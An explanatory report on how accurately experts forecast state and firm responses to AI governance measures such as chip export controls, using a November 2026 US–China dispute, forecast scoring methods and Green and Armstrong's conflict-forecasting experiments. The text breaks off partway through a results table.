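# How accurately experts forecast the responses of states and firms to AI governance agreements

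## What is being forecast, and what it means to beat chance

When a government limits the sale of advanced AI chips to a rival country, the rival can retaliate, find a way around the limit, negotiate, or do nothing. The officials who write the limit have to predict the response, as does anyone who proposes an international agreement on AI, because the same rule can slow a rival down or start a trade war depending on how the rival reacts. Officials mostly get these predictions by asking people who know the countries and companies involved. Judging how accurate the predictions are requires comparing them with what the governments and companies went on to do.

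A dispute from November 2026 illustrates the forecasting task. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting two routes by which Chinese companies had been getting advanced computing power. Overseas data centres now need American approval before they provide substantial capacity to Chinese companies, and exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The Business Times described Beijing's choice of response in *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). China could easily have retaliated by letting the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States expire on 27 November. Chinese companies had also got around American limits before, by renting time in Southeast Asia on Nvidia chips that US rules barred them from buying, according to WPXI's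 *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

Analysts forecast China's reaction before it came. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong thought China would probably respond with targeted measures and keep its trade truce with the United States. The Natixis economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argued in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that Chinese officials needed to negotiate with the friendlier parts of the Trump administration and hold off on new rare-earth controls. China's Commerce Ministry extended the suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January 2027 on 24 November, The Straits Times reported in *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Six days later, the ministry announced export controls on legged robots.

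Wong looks right, but it is hard to say whether the robot controls were among the targeted measures he forecast. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) called them tit-for-tat, and pointed to American restrictions on foreign-made robots from July. The Chinese government gave its reasons as national security and non-proliferation in Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). Wong named no deadline and no list of measures that would count. Nobody can mark such a forecast right or wrong without resolution criteria, the written conditions for deciding a question's outcome.

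### Compute controls and the forms of an AI agreement

Compute controls are rules that limit who may buy, rent or use advanced AI chips, or how much computing a training run (the process that produces an AI model from data) may use. Governments control hardware because, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains, advanced training needs many chips, large numbers of chips are easy to detect and count, and few companies make them. Governments can also loosen these controls. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved some chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists Nvidia's H200 among the eligible chips.

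One possible agreement between states is a training cap, which limits how much computation a developer may use in one training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The paper estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would prohibit repeating some training that developers have already done.

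Under chip tracking, governments locate existing AI chips and follow new ones from the factory. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe how chips could prove their location by exchanging timed signals with servers around the world. They think the chips first need better protection against tampering.

Under mutual inspection, countries send inspectors into each other's data centres to count chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart judge that this could start immediately, given physical access. The need for that access also makes inspection politically difficult.

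A voluntary accord between firms carries no legal penalty for breaking it, so its wording matters a great deal. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?*, an online essay that proposes forecasting questions, illustrates the problem of vague wording with the safety policies of individual developers. Anthropic had promised security that would make non-state attackers "unlikely" to be able to steal its models, but the essay reports finding no statement of how unlikely, or in whose opinion.

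The ambitious forms of agreement are still only proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places the international proposals at the conceptual or early negotiation stage, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for theirs does not yet exist. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but a channel for talks does not itself limit chips or training runs.

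### Response forecasts and adoption forecasts

A response forecast predicts what a government or firm will do because another party has adopted a rule or agreement, for example, "China will restore its minerals ban within sixty days of the new chip rule." An adoption forecast predicts whether anyone will adopt one, for example, "US law will require outside testing of AI systems by the end of 2028."

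Most published forecasts about AI policy concern adoption, for good practical reasons. Adoption produces a dated public text, whereas a response may be secret (as smuggling is), spread over hundreds of firms, or open to dispute about its cause (as with the robot controls). A forecast of responses to an agreement that does not exist must also be conditional, giving the probability of one event if another occurs. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* poses four questions, of which two ask about future US law and one about appointments to Anthropic's board. The other is conditional. It supposes that a leading developer has built a model capable of helping with catastrophic weapons by the end of 2026, and asks whether such a developer will retract, weaken or break a safety commitment by the end of 2027. If no leading developer builds such a model by the 2026 deadline,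 the forecast cannot be scored.

Adoption forecasts still carry some information about responses. Sometimes a forecast is of both, as when Scher and colleagues expect other countries to sign an agreement led by the United States and China, which would be adoption by third countries in response to the first two. Both kinds of forecast also draw on knowledge of what a government wants and what its domestic politics allow, so a forecaster who badly misjudges whether a government will pass its own law gives some reason to doubt her view of how it will react to another government's.

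Success at forecasting adoption is weaker evidence that experts can forecast compliance than failure is evidence that they can't, because legislation follows a known, public procedure and evasion doesn't. The chance that an agreement works is the chance that states adopt it multiplied by the chance that they then comply. Suppose experts put these at 20% and 50%, which gives a 10% chance that the agreement works. If the true chance of compliance is 5%, the chance that it works falls to 1%, and even a perfect record of forecasting adoption would not have revealed the error.

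Proposals for AI agreements contain many forecasts of how states and firms will respond, but nobody has scored them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that further hardware controls would strengthen rival countries' incentive to build their own computing industry. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a cap that the great powers obey mainly to protect their reputations, and expects them to press other states to join. These claims may well be correct, but they come without probabilities or dates, so they can't count toward anyone's forecasting record.

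### Experts and unaided judgment

Unaided judgment is a forecast made from knowledge and thought alone, without a prescribed method, role-play or model, such as a China specialist's answer to a reporter's question. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, studied it by sending people descriptions of real disputes, each with three to six possible decisions, and no instructions on how to choose. They worked by email and could not control how long participants spent or whom they consulted, so "unaided" means that the researchers supplied no forecasting method, though participants may have consulted others.

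An expert is a person with special knowledge of the parties, the policy or the type of dispute, whether or not their past forecasts were accurate. Green and Armstrong sent all eight of their disputes to specialists in conflict management, and those between employers and employees to specialists in industrial relations as well. Other researchers use the word more loosely. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014), a statistical paper on geopolitical forecasts, calls its participants experts, though they rated their own expertise on a five-point scale that began at "not at all expert". Figures for "expert accuracy" can therefore describe quite different groups of people.

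### Random choice, the base rate and the no-change forecast

A percentage of correct forecasts means little without a standard for comparison. The lowest standard is the chance baseline, the accuracy expected from picking at random among the listed options. It is 25% for a question with four options, and it averaged 28% across Green and Armstrong's eight disputes. The baseline depends on which options are listed. Adding two that no informed person would choose to a four-option question lowers it to about 17% without making the question harder.

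The base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases, is a more demanding benchmark. A forecaster who uses it predicts whatever happened most often before. Green and Armstrong give the example of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Instead of asking how likely the United States is to sign it, a forecaster can ask how often the country would sign a treaty that brings certain harm to its interests in return for uncertain benefits. The difficulty is deciding which past cases are comparable. For the November 2026 rule, they might be every American tightening of chip controls, or only those that came during a trade truce. The narrower class is more relevant but has far fewer cases.

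A no-change forecast is a prediction that the present state of affairs will continue. It requires no knowledge of the parties, and in politics it can be very hard to beat. A forecaster using this rule in November 2026 would have predicted that the minerals would keep flowing, and they did stay exempt from the ban. The same rule would have missed the ban itself, which China imposed in December 2024 in retaliation for wider American chip curbs.

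Even this simple rule needs careful wording. The suspension had an expiry date, so the terms of trade would have changed if the Chinese government had done nothing. This made "no new decree" and "no change for exporters" opposite predictions. Trade in the minerals was also still restricted after the extension. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that general licensing requirements and a prohibition on exports to US military users stayed in force.

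A forecaster can beat random choice and still do worse than a forecast of no change every time. In an invented example, a government issues 20 chip rules, and after each one an analyst predicts whether the rival's main reaction within sixty days will be to retaliate, evade, open talks, or do nothing new. The rival does nothing new in 14 cases and something in the other 6. The analyst correctly predicts 6 of the 14 and 3 of the 6, which is 9 out of 20, or 45%. Random choice would average 5 out of 20 and would reach 9 or more only about 4% of the time, so the analyst very likely has some skill. But always predicting "nothing new" would have scored 14 out of 20, or 70%.

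The analyst may still be useful, because she identified 3 of the 6 real reactions, and the no-change forecast can never identify any. A minister who fears retaliation might accept her false alarms to get those three warnings. A count of correct answers doesn't show that difference or how confident she was, so researchers prefer scores computed from stated probabilities.

### Why a strategic response differs from a trend

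Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times. An estimate like this extends a trend in demand and construction. Data centres don't react to the forecast, but the Commerce Department wrote the rule to reduce the quantity being forecast.

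A response forecast predicts what a party with goals will do, and those goals can conflict. Beijing wanted access to chips and a stable truce, but in Wong's view it was also under pressure to show that it would not give in to bullying. Goals also differ inside a government. Garcia Herrero attributed the American curbs to divisions within the Trump administration.

The party also has reasons to hide its intentions. On 17 November the Chinese Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures "if the US persists" and asked for consultation in the same statement (The Straits Times, *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). Such a threat is meant to change American behaviour, whether or not the ministry plans to carry it out. If it succeeds, no retaliation follows, and an analyst who called it a bluff appears to have been right even if the ministry had meant it.

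Green and Armstrong point out that decision-makers may also act to avoid a predicted outcome, which makes the feedback unreliable. If American advisers had predicted that a draft chip rule would bring back the minerals ban, officials could have softened the draft. The prediction would then have counted as an error, although it may have been true of the rule as first written. Green and Armstrong think such conditions make it hard for experts to learn from experience, particularly since major conflicts are rare, differ from one another and often outlast the expert's time in the job.

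The rule can change as well, sometimes before anyone has had time to adapt. In September 2025 the Commerce Department issued an export-control measure called the Affiliates Rule. China announced restrictions on rare earths on 9 October. Both sides suspended their measures after talks between Trump and Xi. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) dates the American suspension to six weeks after the rule appeared. A forecast of how Chinese firms would adapt to the rule over the following year would have concerned a rule that was suspended for most of that year.

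### What evidence exists

No published study appears to have scored a large set of forecasts of how states or firms respond to AI agreements, mainly because there have been almost no such agreements. Evidence has to come from related cases, each of which differs from AI agreements in its own way.

The closest evidence comes from experiments on other conflicts. In *The Ombudsman*, Green and Armstrong (2007) compared 106 expert forecasts with 169 by novices and found that the experts did little better than guessing. Participants had to predict decisions by parties with opposed interests, as forecasters of responses to AI governance agreements must, but the study covered only eight disputes, none involving AI.

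Forecasting tournaments offer much larger samples. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) describes a tournament that the US government funded from 2010, in which teams competed to produce the best probabilities for world events. The data in *Probability aggregation in time-series* cover 166 yes-or-no questions from 2011 to 2013, and the participants knew that the researchers would score their accuracy. The questions concerned real events with deadlines, but they covered geopolitics in general.

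Forecasts about AI policy with specific dates are closer to this report's subject, and enough time has passed to check some of them, but they are mostly about whether policies will be adopted. American chip controls since 2022 have led to responses by the Chinese government and by companies on both sides. The predictions made before those responses tend to be like Wong's, sensible remarks to a journalist without numbers.

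We lack a series of probabilities, written down before each rule took effect, for what a named government or firm would do by a stated date. Twenty such forecasts would be barely enough to distinguish the hypothetical analyst's 45% from luck. That calculation also assumes the cases are independent, but successive rules in one dispute between two governments are not.

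## How forecasts are scored against outcomes

Researchers could have scored Brian Wong's forecast of China's reaction to the November 2026 chip rule if he had been answering a written question with set options, a deadline and resolution criteria. On 17 November, for example, someone might have asked whether China's Commerce Ministry would, by the end of the month, let its minerals ban return, announce export controls on another product, do both, or do neither. The resolution criteria could name the ministry's published announcements as the evidence. Exactly one of the four options has to come true.

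Suppose an analyst gave 10% to the return of the ban, 30% to controls on another product, 5% to both and 55% to neither. The ministry extended the suspension and announced its robot controls before the end of the month, so the outcome was "controls on another product". If the question had counted only controls that the ministry called a reply to the chip rule, the outcome would have been "neither", because the ministry gave other reasons. The looser wording has a drawback too, because it counts controls that Beijing might have imposed without any chip rule.

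### From probabilities to a score

The crudest score is percent correct, the number of correct forecasts divided by the total number of forecasts. The analyst gets no credit, because she thought "neither" was the most likely outcome. A colleague who had put 99% on "neither" would also have got no credit.

The Brier score uses the probabilities themselves. For yes-or-no questions it is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

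where N is the number of questions, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Saying 15% about an event that then happens costs (0.15 − 1)² = 0.7225, and saying 50% costs 0.25. Since 50% costs 0.25 whichever way the question turns out, 0.25 is the usual mark of a forecaster who knows nothing.

When a question has more than two options, researchers add up the squared gaps for all of them. The analyst's score is 0.10² + 0.70² + 0.05² + 0.55² = 0.805, slightly worse than the 0.75 she would have got by giving every option 25%. This version runs from 0 to 2, and some authors also use it for yes-or-no questions. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) defines the Brier score as 2(p − o)², which doubles every score, so readers have to check the scale before comparing results from different studies.

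The log score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log score = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

A lower log score is also better. The analyst scores −ln 0.30 = 1.20, while equal probabilities would have scored 1.39. She therefore does better than equal probabilities on the log score but worse on the Brier score, which also penalises her for putting so much probability on a single wrong option. Either score is a reasonable choice, so a researcher should choose between them before seeing the outcomes.

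The Brier and log scores differ most on rare events. If something happens that a forecaster put at 1%, the Brier penalty is 0.98, and at 0.1% it is 0.998, which is practically the same. The log penalty rises from 4.6 to 6.9, and it is infinite for a forecaster who said 0%. For a response such as a blockade, the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters to a government, which is a reason to use the log score.

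A skill score compares either result with a baseline:

Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score)

A skill score of 20% means that the forecaster's error was a fifth smaller than the baseline's, and a negative score means that it was larger. Anyone who uses "no change" as the baseline should not treat it as certain. Of the 20 invented chip rules in the previous section, 14 were followed by nothing new from the rival. Predicting "nothing new" with certainty for every rule gives a Brier score of 0.30, whereas predicting it at 70% gives 0.21. An analyst who scores between the two has beaten the baseline only when it is stated too confidently.

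Forecasters can also look skilled because they answered easy questions. ForecastBench, a benchmark that poses about 500 questions every two weeks, adjusts for this. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the benchmark's official score was a Brier score corrected for difficulty until March 2026, when it switched to an adjusted Brier index. On some questions, the earlier score measured difficulty by the squared error of a market price. Correcting for difficulty requires other forecasts of the same question, and a one-off question about an AI agreement may have none.

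### Why the Brier and log scores reward honesty

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can expect her best score by reporting the probability she really believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Suppose that she believes the chance of retaliation is q and reports p. Her expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

If a forecaster believes a state will comply with an agreement with probability q and reports probability p, her expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. She can't change q(1 − q) through her report, and (p − q)² is zero only when she reports what she believes. The expected log score, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is also lowest at p = q.

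The squaring is needed to reward honest forecasts. If the penalty were the plain gap between probability and outcome, a forecaster who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would do best to exaggerate. Percent correct also falls short. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) classes it as proper but not strictly proper, because on a yes-or-no question it depends only on which side of 50% the forecast falls. A forecaster can't improve her expected score by misreporting her belief, but she can exaggerate without lowering it, since 51% and 99% get the same score.

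Prizes can undo a scoring rule's incentive to report honest probabilities. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of AI experts, which uses the Brier score for probabilities. They caution that large prizes for top performers can encourage more extreme forecasts. If only the winner is paid, a forecaster gains more from a long shot that might put her in first place than from a respectable average score.

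For quantities, such as the number of chips that smugglers will bring into a country, the survey asks for percentiles. A forecaster might give 50,000 chips as the 25th percentile, meaning a 25% chance of fewer than 50,000. Murphy and colleagues penalise a 25th percentile more heavily if it is above the outcome than if it is below it by the same amount, and do the opposite for the 75th, so forecasters do best by reporting the percentiles they believe.

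### Calibration and discrimination

A Brier score mixes two abilities. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, and discrimination is how well a forecaster gives different probabilities to events that occur and events that don't. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits the standard way of separating them to a 1973 paper by the meteorologist Allan Murphy. Researchers group the questions by the probability stated, and then

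Brier score = ō(1 − ō) − Σ w(ōₖ − ō)² + Σ w(pₖ − ōₖ)²

Here ō is the fraction of events that occurred across all questions, ōₖ is the fraction that occurred in group k, pₖ is the probability stated for that group, and w is the group's share of the questions. The first term, ō(1 − ō), is uncertainty. It equals the score of someone who forecast ō for every question, and it is highest when half the events occur. The total score is uncertainty minus discrimination plus calibration error.

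A hypothetical forecaster answers ten questions about how governments will respond to new rules. She gives a 20% probability to each of five events, one of which occurs, and 60% to each of the other five, three of which occur. Her squared errors add up to 0.80 for the first five and 1.20 for the other five, so her Brier score, the average squared error, is 2.00 ÷ 10 = 0.20.

Four of the ten events occurred, so the uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Each group's rate differs from the overall 40% by 20 percentage points, so discrimination is 0.2² = 0.04. Her calibration error is zero because events she put at 20% happened 20% of the time and events she put at 60% happened 60% of the time. Her overall score is therefore 0.24 − 0.04 + 0 = 0.20, and her skill score is 1 − 0.20/0.24, or about 17%.

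A bolder colleague sorts the questions into the same two groups but says 5% and 95%.

| Forecaster | Correct | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 20% and 60% | 7 of 10 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.20 | 17% |
| Says 5% and 95% | 7 of 10 | 0.04 | 0.0725 | 0.2725 | −14% |
| Says 40% every time | 6 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0% |

The bold colleague ties with the careful forecaster and beats the base rate on percent correct, but he does worse than the base rate on the Brier score. His advice may still be useful. If a minister knew from a long record that the events he called 95% likely happened about 60% of the time, she could correct for it, but nobody can extract information from a forecaster who says 40% every time.

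Comparing forecasters with the base rate in the table is also unfair to them, because nobody knew in advance that four of the ten events would occur. If past cases had suggested 25%, a forecaster using that figure would have scored 0.2625, and the careful forecaster's skill would have been about 24%. Studies that compute the base rate from the outcomes therefore somewhat understate their forecasters' skill.

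*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended the split to questions with more than two options, which include most questions about strategic responses. According to *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, researchers still debate how best to compute the parts. One difficulty is that when forecasters use many different probabilities, each group contains only a few questions.

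### Why small samples mislead

The ten-question record is less impressive than it looks. If one government had made a different decision and one of the three events in the 60% group had not happened, the forecaster's Brier score would have been 0.22 and the base rate's 0.21. Her skill score would have dropped from 17% to about −5%.

Her perfect calibration is also partly luck. Even if the true chances were exactly 20% and 60%, the counts would be one and three only about one time in seven. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* notes that chance in the outcomes adds error to any estimate of skill.

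Small advantages over chance are harder still to establish. Take the figures of 32% and 28%, which are the experts' accuracy and the chance baseline in Green and Armstrong's eight disputes. Suppose that a researcher wants a test that mistakes a pure guesser for a skilled forecaster at most 5% of the time, and that detects a true accuracy of 32% in 80% of attempts. The normal approximation gives the number of cases needed:

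n = [(1.645 × √(0.28 × 0.72) + 0.842 × √(0.32 × 0.68)) ÷ 0.04]² ≈ 800

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve for 5% and 80%, and 0.04 is the difference to be detected. Because the formula squares this difference, detecting a large advantage takes far fewer cases. The same test needs only about 30 cases to tell 50% accuracy from 28%. A researcher with a few dozen cases can therefore tell whether experts are very good, but not whether they are slightly better than chance.

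The 800 cases also have to be independent, and forecasts of the same conflict are not. If a leader makes an unexpected concession, every expert who predicted defiance is wrong at once. Under the standard statistical correction, n forecasts in groups of m, with correlation ρ within each group, are equivalent to about n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If a hundred experts each forecast the same eight conflicts, they produce 800 forecasts, but with a correlation of 0.2 these are equivalent to about 38 independent ones. Recruiting more experts would never raise that figure above 40, so going higher requires more conflicts.

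Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) write that scoring individual forecasters reliably enough requires 100 or more questions that resolve soon. Forecasting tournaments can supply that many, but chip controls and AI agreements produce only a handful of new rules a year.

### Forecasts that depend on a policy

Researchers can score a conditional forecast only if its condition occurs. If an expert forecasts the response to each of ten possible rules and officials adopt two, researchers can score only two of her forecasts. Those two are also unrepresentative, because officials tend to pick rules they expect to go well, so her forecasts about the most dangerous options may never be tested.

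*The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (2026), a paper about AI models that predict people's responses, lists three requirements for a direct test: an experimenter or a system selects the action, a real person responds, and researchers compare the measured response with a forecast based on the action. No experimenter can assign export controls to the US government, and researchers who work from the historical record can't compare the moves governments chose to make with moves they never made.

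An accurate conditional forecast doesn't give the effect of a policy. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of mask mandates during the Covid-19 pandemic. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives might still expect more deaths if the government mandates them than if it doesn't, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying.

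With chip controls, the bias could be in the opposite direction. In a hypothetical case, relations between the United States and China are equally likely to be calm or tense, and a new chip rule always adds 20 percentage points to the chance of new Chinese export controls. The chance rises from 10% to 30% in calm times and from 50% to 70% in tense ones. Officials adopt the rule 80% of the time when relations are calm and 20% of the time when they are tense. The chance of Chinese controls is then 38% if officials adopt the rule and 42% if they don't. Both figures are correct, and a forecaster who gave them would score well, but an official who compared them would conclude that the rule made China slightly less likely to impose controls.

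Karger and colleagues propose asking instead what would happen if the government adopted the policy immediately, with everything else held equal. This question addresses the effect that the official cares about, but the forecasts can't be fully checked, because we can observe only what happens with the policy or what happens without it, not both.

Scoring is harder still because, as Green and Armstrong point out, officials may act to avoid a predicted outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that in such cases there may be no single probability that would still be correct once announced. It also shows that giving a separate probability for each action solves the problem, provided that the forecast affects the outcome only through the action chosen. This condition can easily fail in diplomacy.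 If an American forecast that Beijing will back down becomes public, the forecast may itself make Beijing less willing to do so.

Boeken and colleagues also prove that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail to reward honesty when forecasts affect outcomes, even if that condition holds. In a simple case, officials have promised to adopt whichever of two draft rules has the lower forecast chance of retaliation. Their adviser believes the chance is 40% for the mild draft and 95% for the strict one. If she reports both numbers honestly, they adopt the mild draft, and her expected Brier score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, where lower is better. If she instead claims 100% for the mild draft, they adopt the strict one, and her expected score is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. She gets a much better score by causing the officials to adopt the draft she thinks is more likely to provoke retaliation, and nobody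 can check her false forecast because the mild draft is never adopted.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a known way to keep advisers honest: choose the action partly at random, so that every option has some chance of being adopted, and adjust the scores for those chances. Governments are very unlikely to choose export controls even partly at random, so advisers' concern for their reputations is more likely to keep them honest than a scoring formula is.

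Many published predictions can't be scored directly because they contain no probability. If Wong's "probably" meant 55%, his Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.20 if he was right and 0.30 if he was wrong. If it meant 90%, the scores would be 0.01 and 0.81. A researcher who assigns a number to "probably" is therefore partly scoring her own guess about what the forecaster meant.

### Scoring against a panel's judgment

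Some outcomes are decades away, and others, like the effect of a policy, can never be observed. When scoring forecasts of such outcomes, researchers usually use other people's judgment as a substitute. Under reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues' method, organisers divide forecasters with strong records into two groups and pay each person according to how closely she predicts the other group's median forecast. If she expects the other group to work hard and judge well, her best strategy is to do the same.

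Researchers tested reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting each other's estimates, on questions whose answers later became known. They randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, ordinary proper scoring, or a control group with no accuracy incentive. Forecasters under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those under proper scoring, and both groups beat the control group. In a second study, skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect Covid-19 deaths, and the researchers used these predictions to rank the policies.

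*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls the results very promising but argues that the first experiment was closer to scoring against a stand-in for the truth than to reciprocal scoring. It also argues that the second only demonstrates how to use the method, since nobody can observe the true effects. The first experiment is still evidence that people try as hard for a panel's approval as for a correct answer, but it provides little evidence about whether the panel is right on questions nobody can check.

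The method has known weaknesses. Forecasters could all settle on the same lazy answer and collect the prize. Someone with private information has a reason to leave it out if she thinks the other group lacks it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. Large teams do not help with a mistake that everyone shares. If every China specialist on both teams wrongly believes that Beijing will always negotiate, they will still predict each other's answers perfectly.

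The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, used a similar measure. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that superforecasters in the top fifth at predicting other people's forecasts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the bottom fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the better predictors plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best. The pattern may instead arise because people tend to expect others to agree with them, so anyone whose view is close to the average will predict the average well.

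Statistical substitutes for outcomes have done better where researchers could check them. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) scored more than 1,000 people on their predictions about over 100 geopolitical events without using the outcomes, and the scores closely approximated their true Brier scores. However, all these events resolved within months, and a method that identifies good forecasters of near-term events may not work for responses to a kind of agreement that has never existed.

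The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel uses several approaches to scoring. Murphy and colleagues resolve questions from public data where they can. Where no data exist, they plan to ask the panel on the resolution date for its best estimate of the true value and score earlier forecasts against that. They may also score forecasts against other panelists' forecasts, though no question in the first three surveys used this method. They leave some questions unscored, including one about how much AI would affect society by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how the panel answered that question again in 2026. Repeating the question shows how opinion has changed, but not whether it has become more accurate.

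A dispute over one of the panel's 2025 questions shows how easily this kind of scoring goes wrong. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI systems match or surpass the best human minds and workers. The survey then asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, but the report published in November 2025 presented this as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

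Readers objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, that 90% of the panel would recognise it if it happened, and that 15% would choose "rapid" even if it didn't. She should expect a share of 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15% = 22.5%, more than twice her own probability. Another expert who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects the panel to be unanimous and correct either way, would answer 23%, so the survey would record almost the same number for two quite different beliefs.

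The researchers had a good reason to word the question indirectly. People in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario came true, but a forecast of how they will vote can be scored against the actual count. Critics replied that readers mainly wanted to know how likely the experts thought rapid progress was, and that the survey could have asked for that probability as well as the predicted vote. Asking for both would also suit a question about whether China had retaliated against a chip rule, since a future panel might have to judge China's motives.

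By early December 2025, the institute had corrected its report to describe 23% as the share of panelists the average expert expected to choose "rapid". Its researchers maintained that the mistake, which concerned one of 18 questions, did not affect their main findings. The correction could not establish what the respondents had meant. At least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question, and nobody knows how many others answered with a probability instead of a share of panelists.

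## Eight disguised conflicts: experts, game theorists and role-players

The most direct test of whether experts can predict an opponent's decision used disputes that had already ended. The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong gave people descriptions of real conflicts with the names changed and the endings left out, then asked them to pick each ending from a list. Because the researchers knew the outcomes, they could score the answers immediately.

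*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared students, game theorists and role-players on six conflicts, four of which Armstrong had used in earlier experiments. (Game theory is the mathematical study of choices that depend on what other people choose.) *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) dropped one of the six conflicts and added three. Green and Armstrong then sent the resulting eight to specialists.

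### Hiding real disputes

One conflict was a 2001 takeover battle. Managers of CenturyTel, an American regional telephone company, offered to sell their mobile business to a larger company, Alltel. Alltel declined, then bid for all of CenturyTel at 40% above its share price. CenturyTel's board resisted, and Alltel appealed to the outside shareholders.

Participants read this story with the companies renamed Localville and Expander. They chose among four endings: the bid failed completely, Expander bought only the mobile business, the takeover succeeded at about the price offered, or it succeeded at a much higher one. In reality, Alltel bought the mobile business, which it had initially turned down.

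In the other conflicts, Dutch artists demanded financial support from their government, which gave in. American football players wanted a larger share of the league's revenue and went on strike for most of the season. The board of British Steel, disguised as "Zenith", argued over investing in new plants and bought two. An appliance maker proposed selling through supermarkets and won a long-term commitment. Nurses went on strike over pay, an employee of a students' association contested the grading of her job, and Iraq and Syria prepared for war over a river.

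Green checked several descriptions with people who knew the disputes. The chief negotiators on both sides of the nurses' strike helped him, and a professor who had worked at British Steel confirmed that the steel case was accurate. The researchers also asked participants whether they recognised a conflict and discarded the answers of those who identified it.

Green and Armstrong let the specialists choose which conflicts to forecast. To recruit game theorists, Green wrote to 558 people, mostly members of the Game Theory Society, and 21 returned forecasts. Most of those who gave a reason for refusing said they were too busy, but ten objected that game theory did not suit the problems or that the descriptions contained too little information. One of the ten called game theory "a mediocre predictor of actual behaviour". The game theorists were unpaid but knew Green would publish their names.

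### What each group got right

The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts, with the number of forecasts in brackets. Novices were students using unaided judgment. Role-players were mostly students who acted out a dispute in groups, and each group's decision counted as one forecast. The first three columns of figures come from Green and Armstrong's study of experts and the last two from Green's 2005 paper.

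| Conflict | Chance | Novices | Experts | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17 | 5 (39) | 10 (20) | 6 (17) | 29 (14) |
| Telephone takeover | 25 | 10 (10) | 0 (8) | 0 (7) | 40 (10) |
| Football pay | 25 | 27 (15) | 18 (11) | 29 (17) | 60 (10) |
| Job grading | 25 | 44 (9) | 31 (13) | 43 (7) | 60 (10) |
| Steel investment | 33 | 29 (21) | 36 (14) | 22 (18) | 59 (17) |
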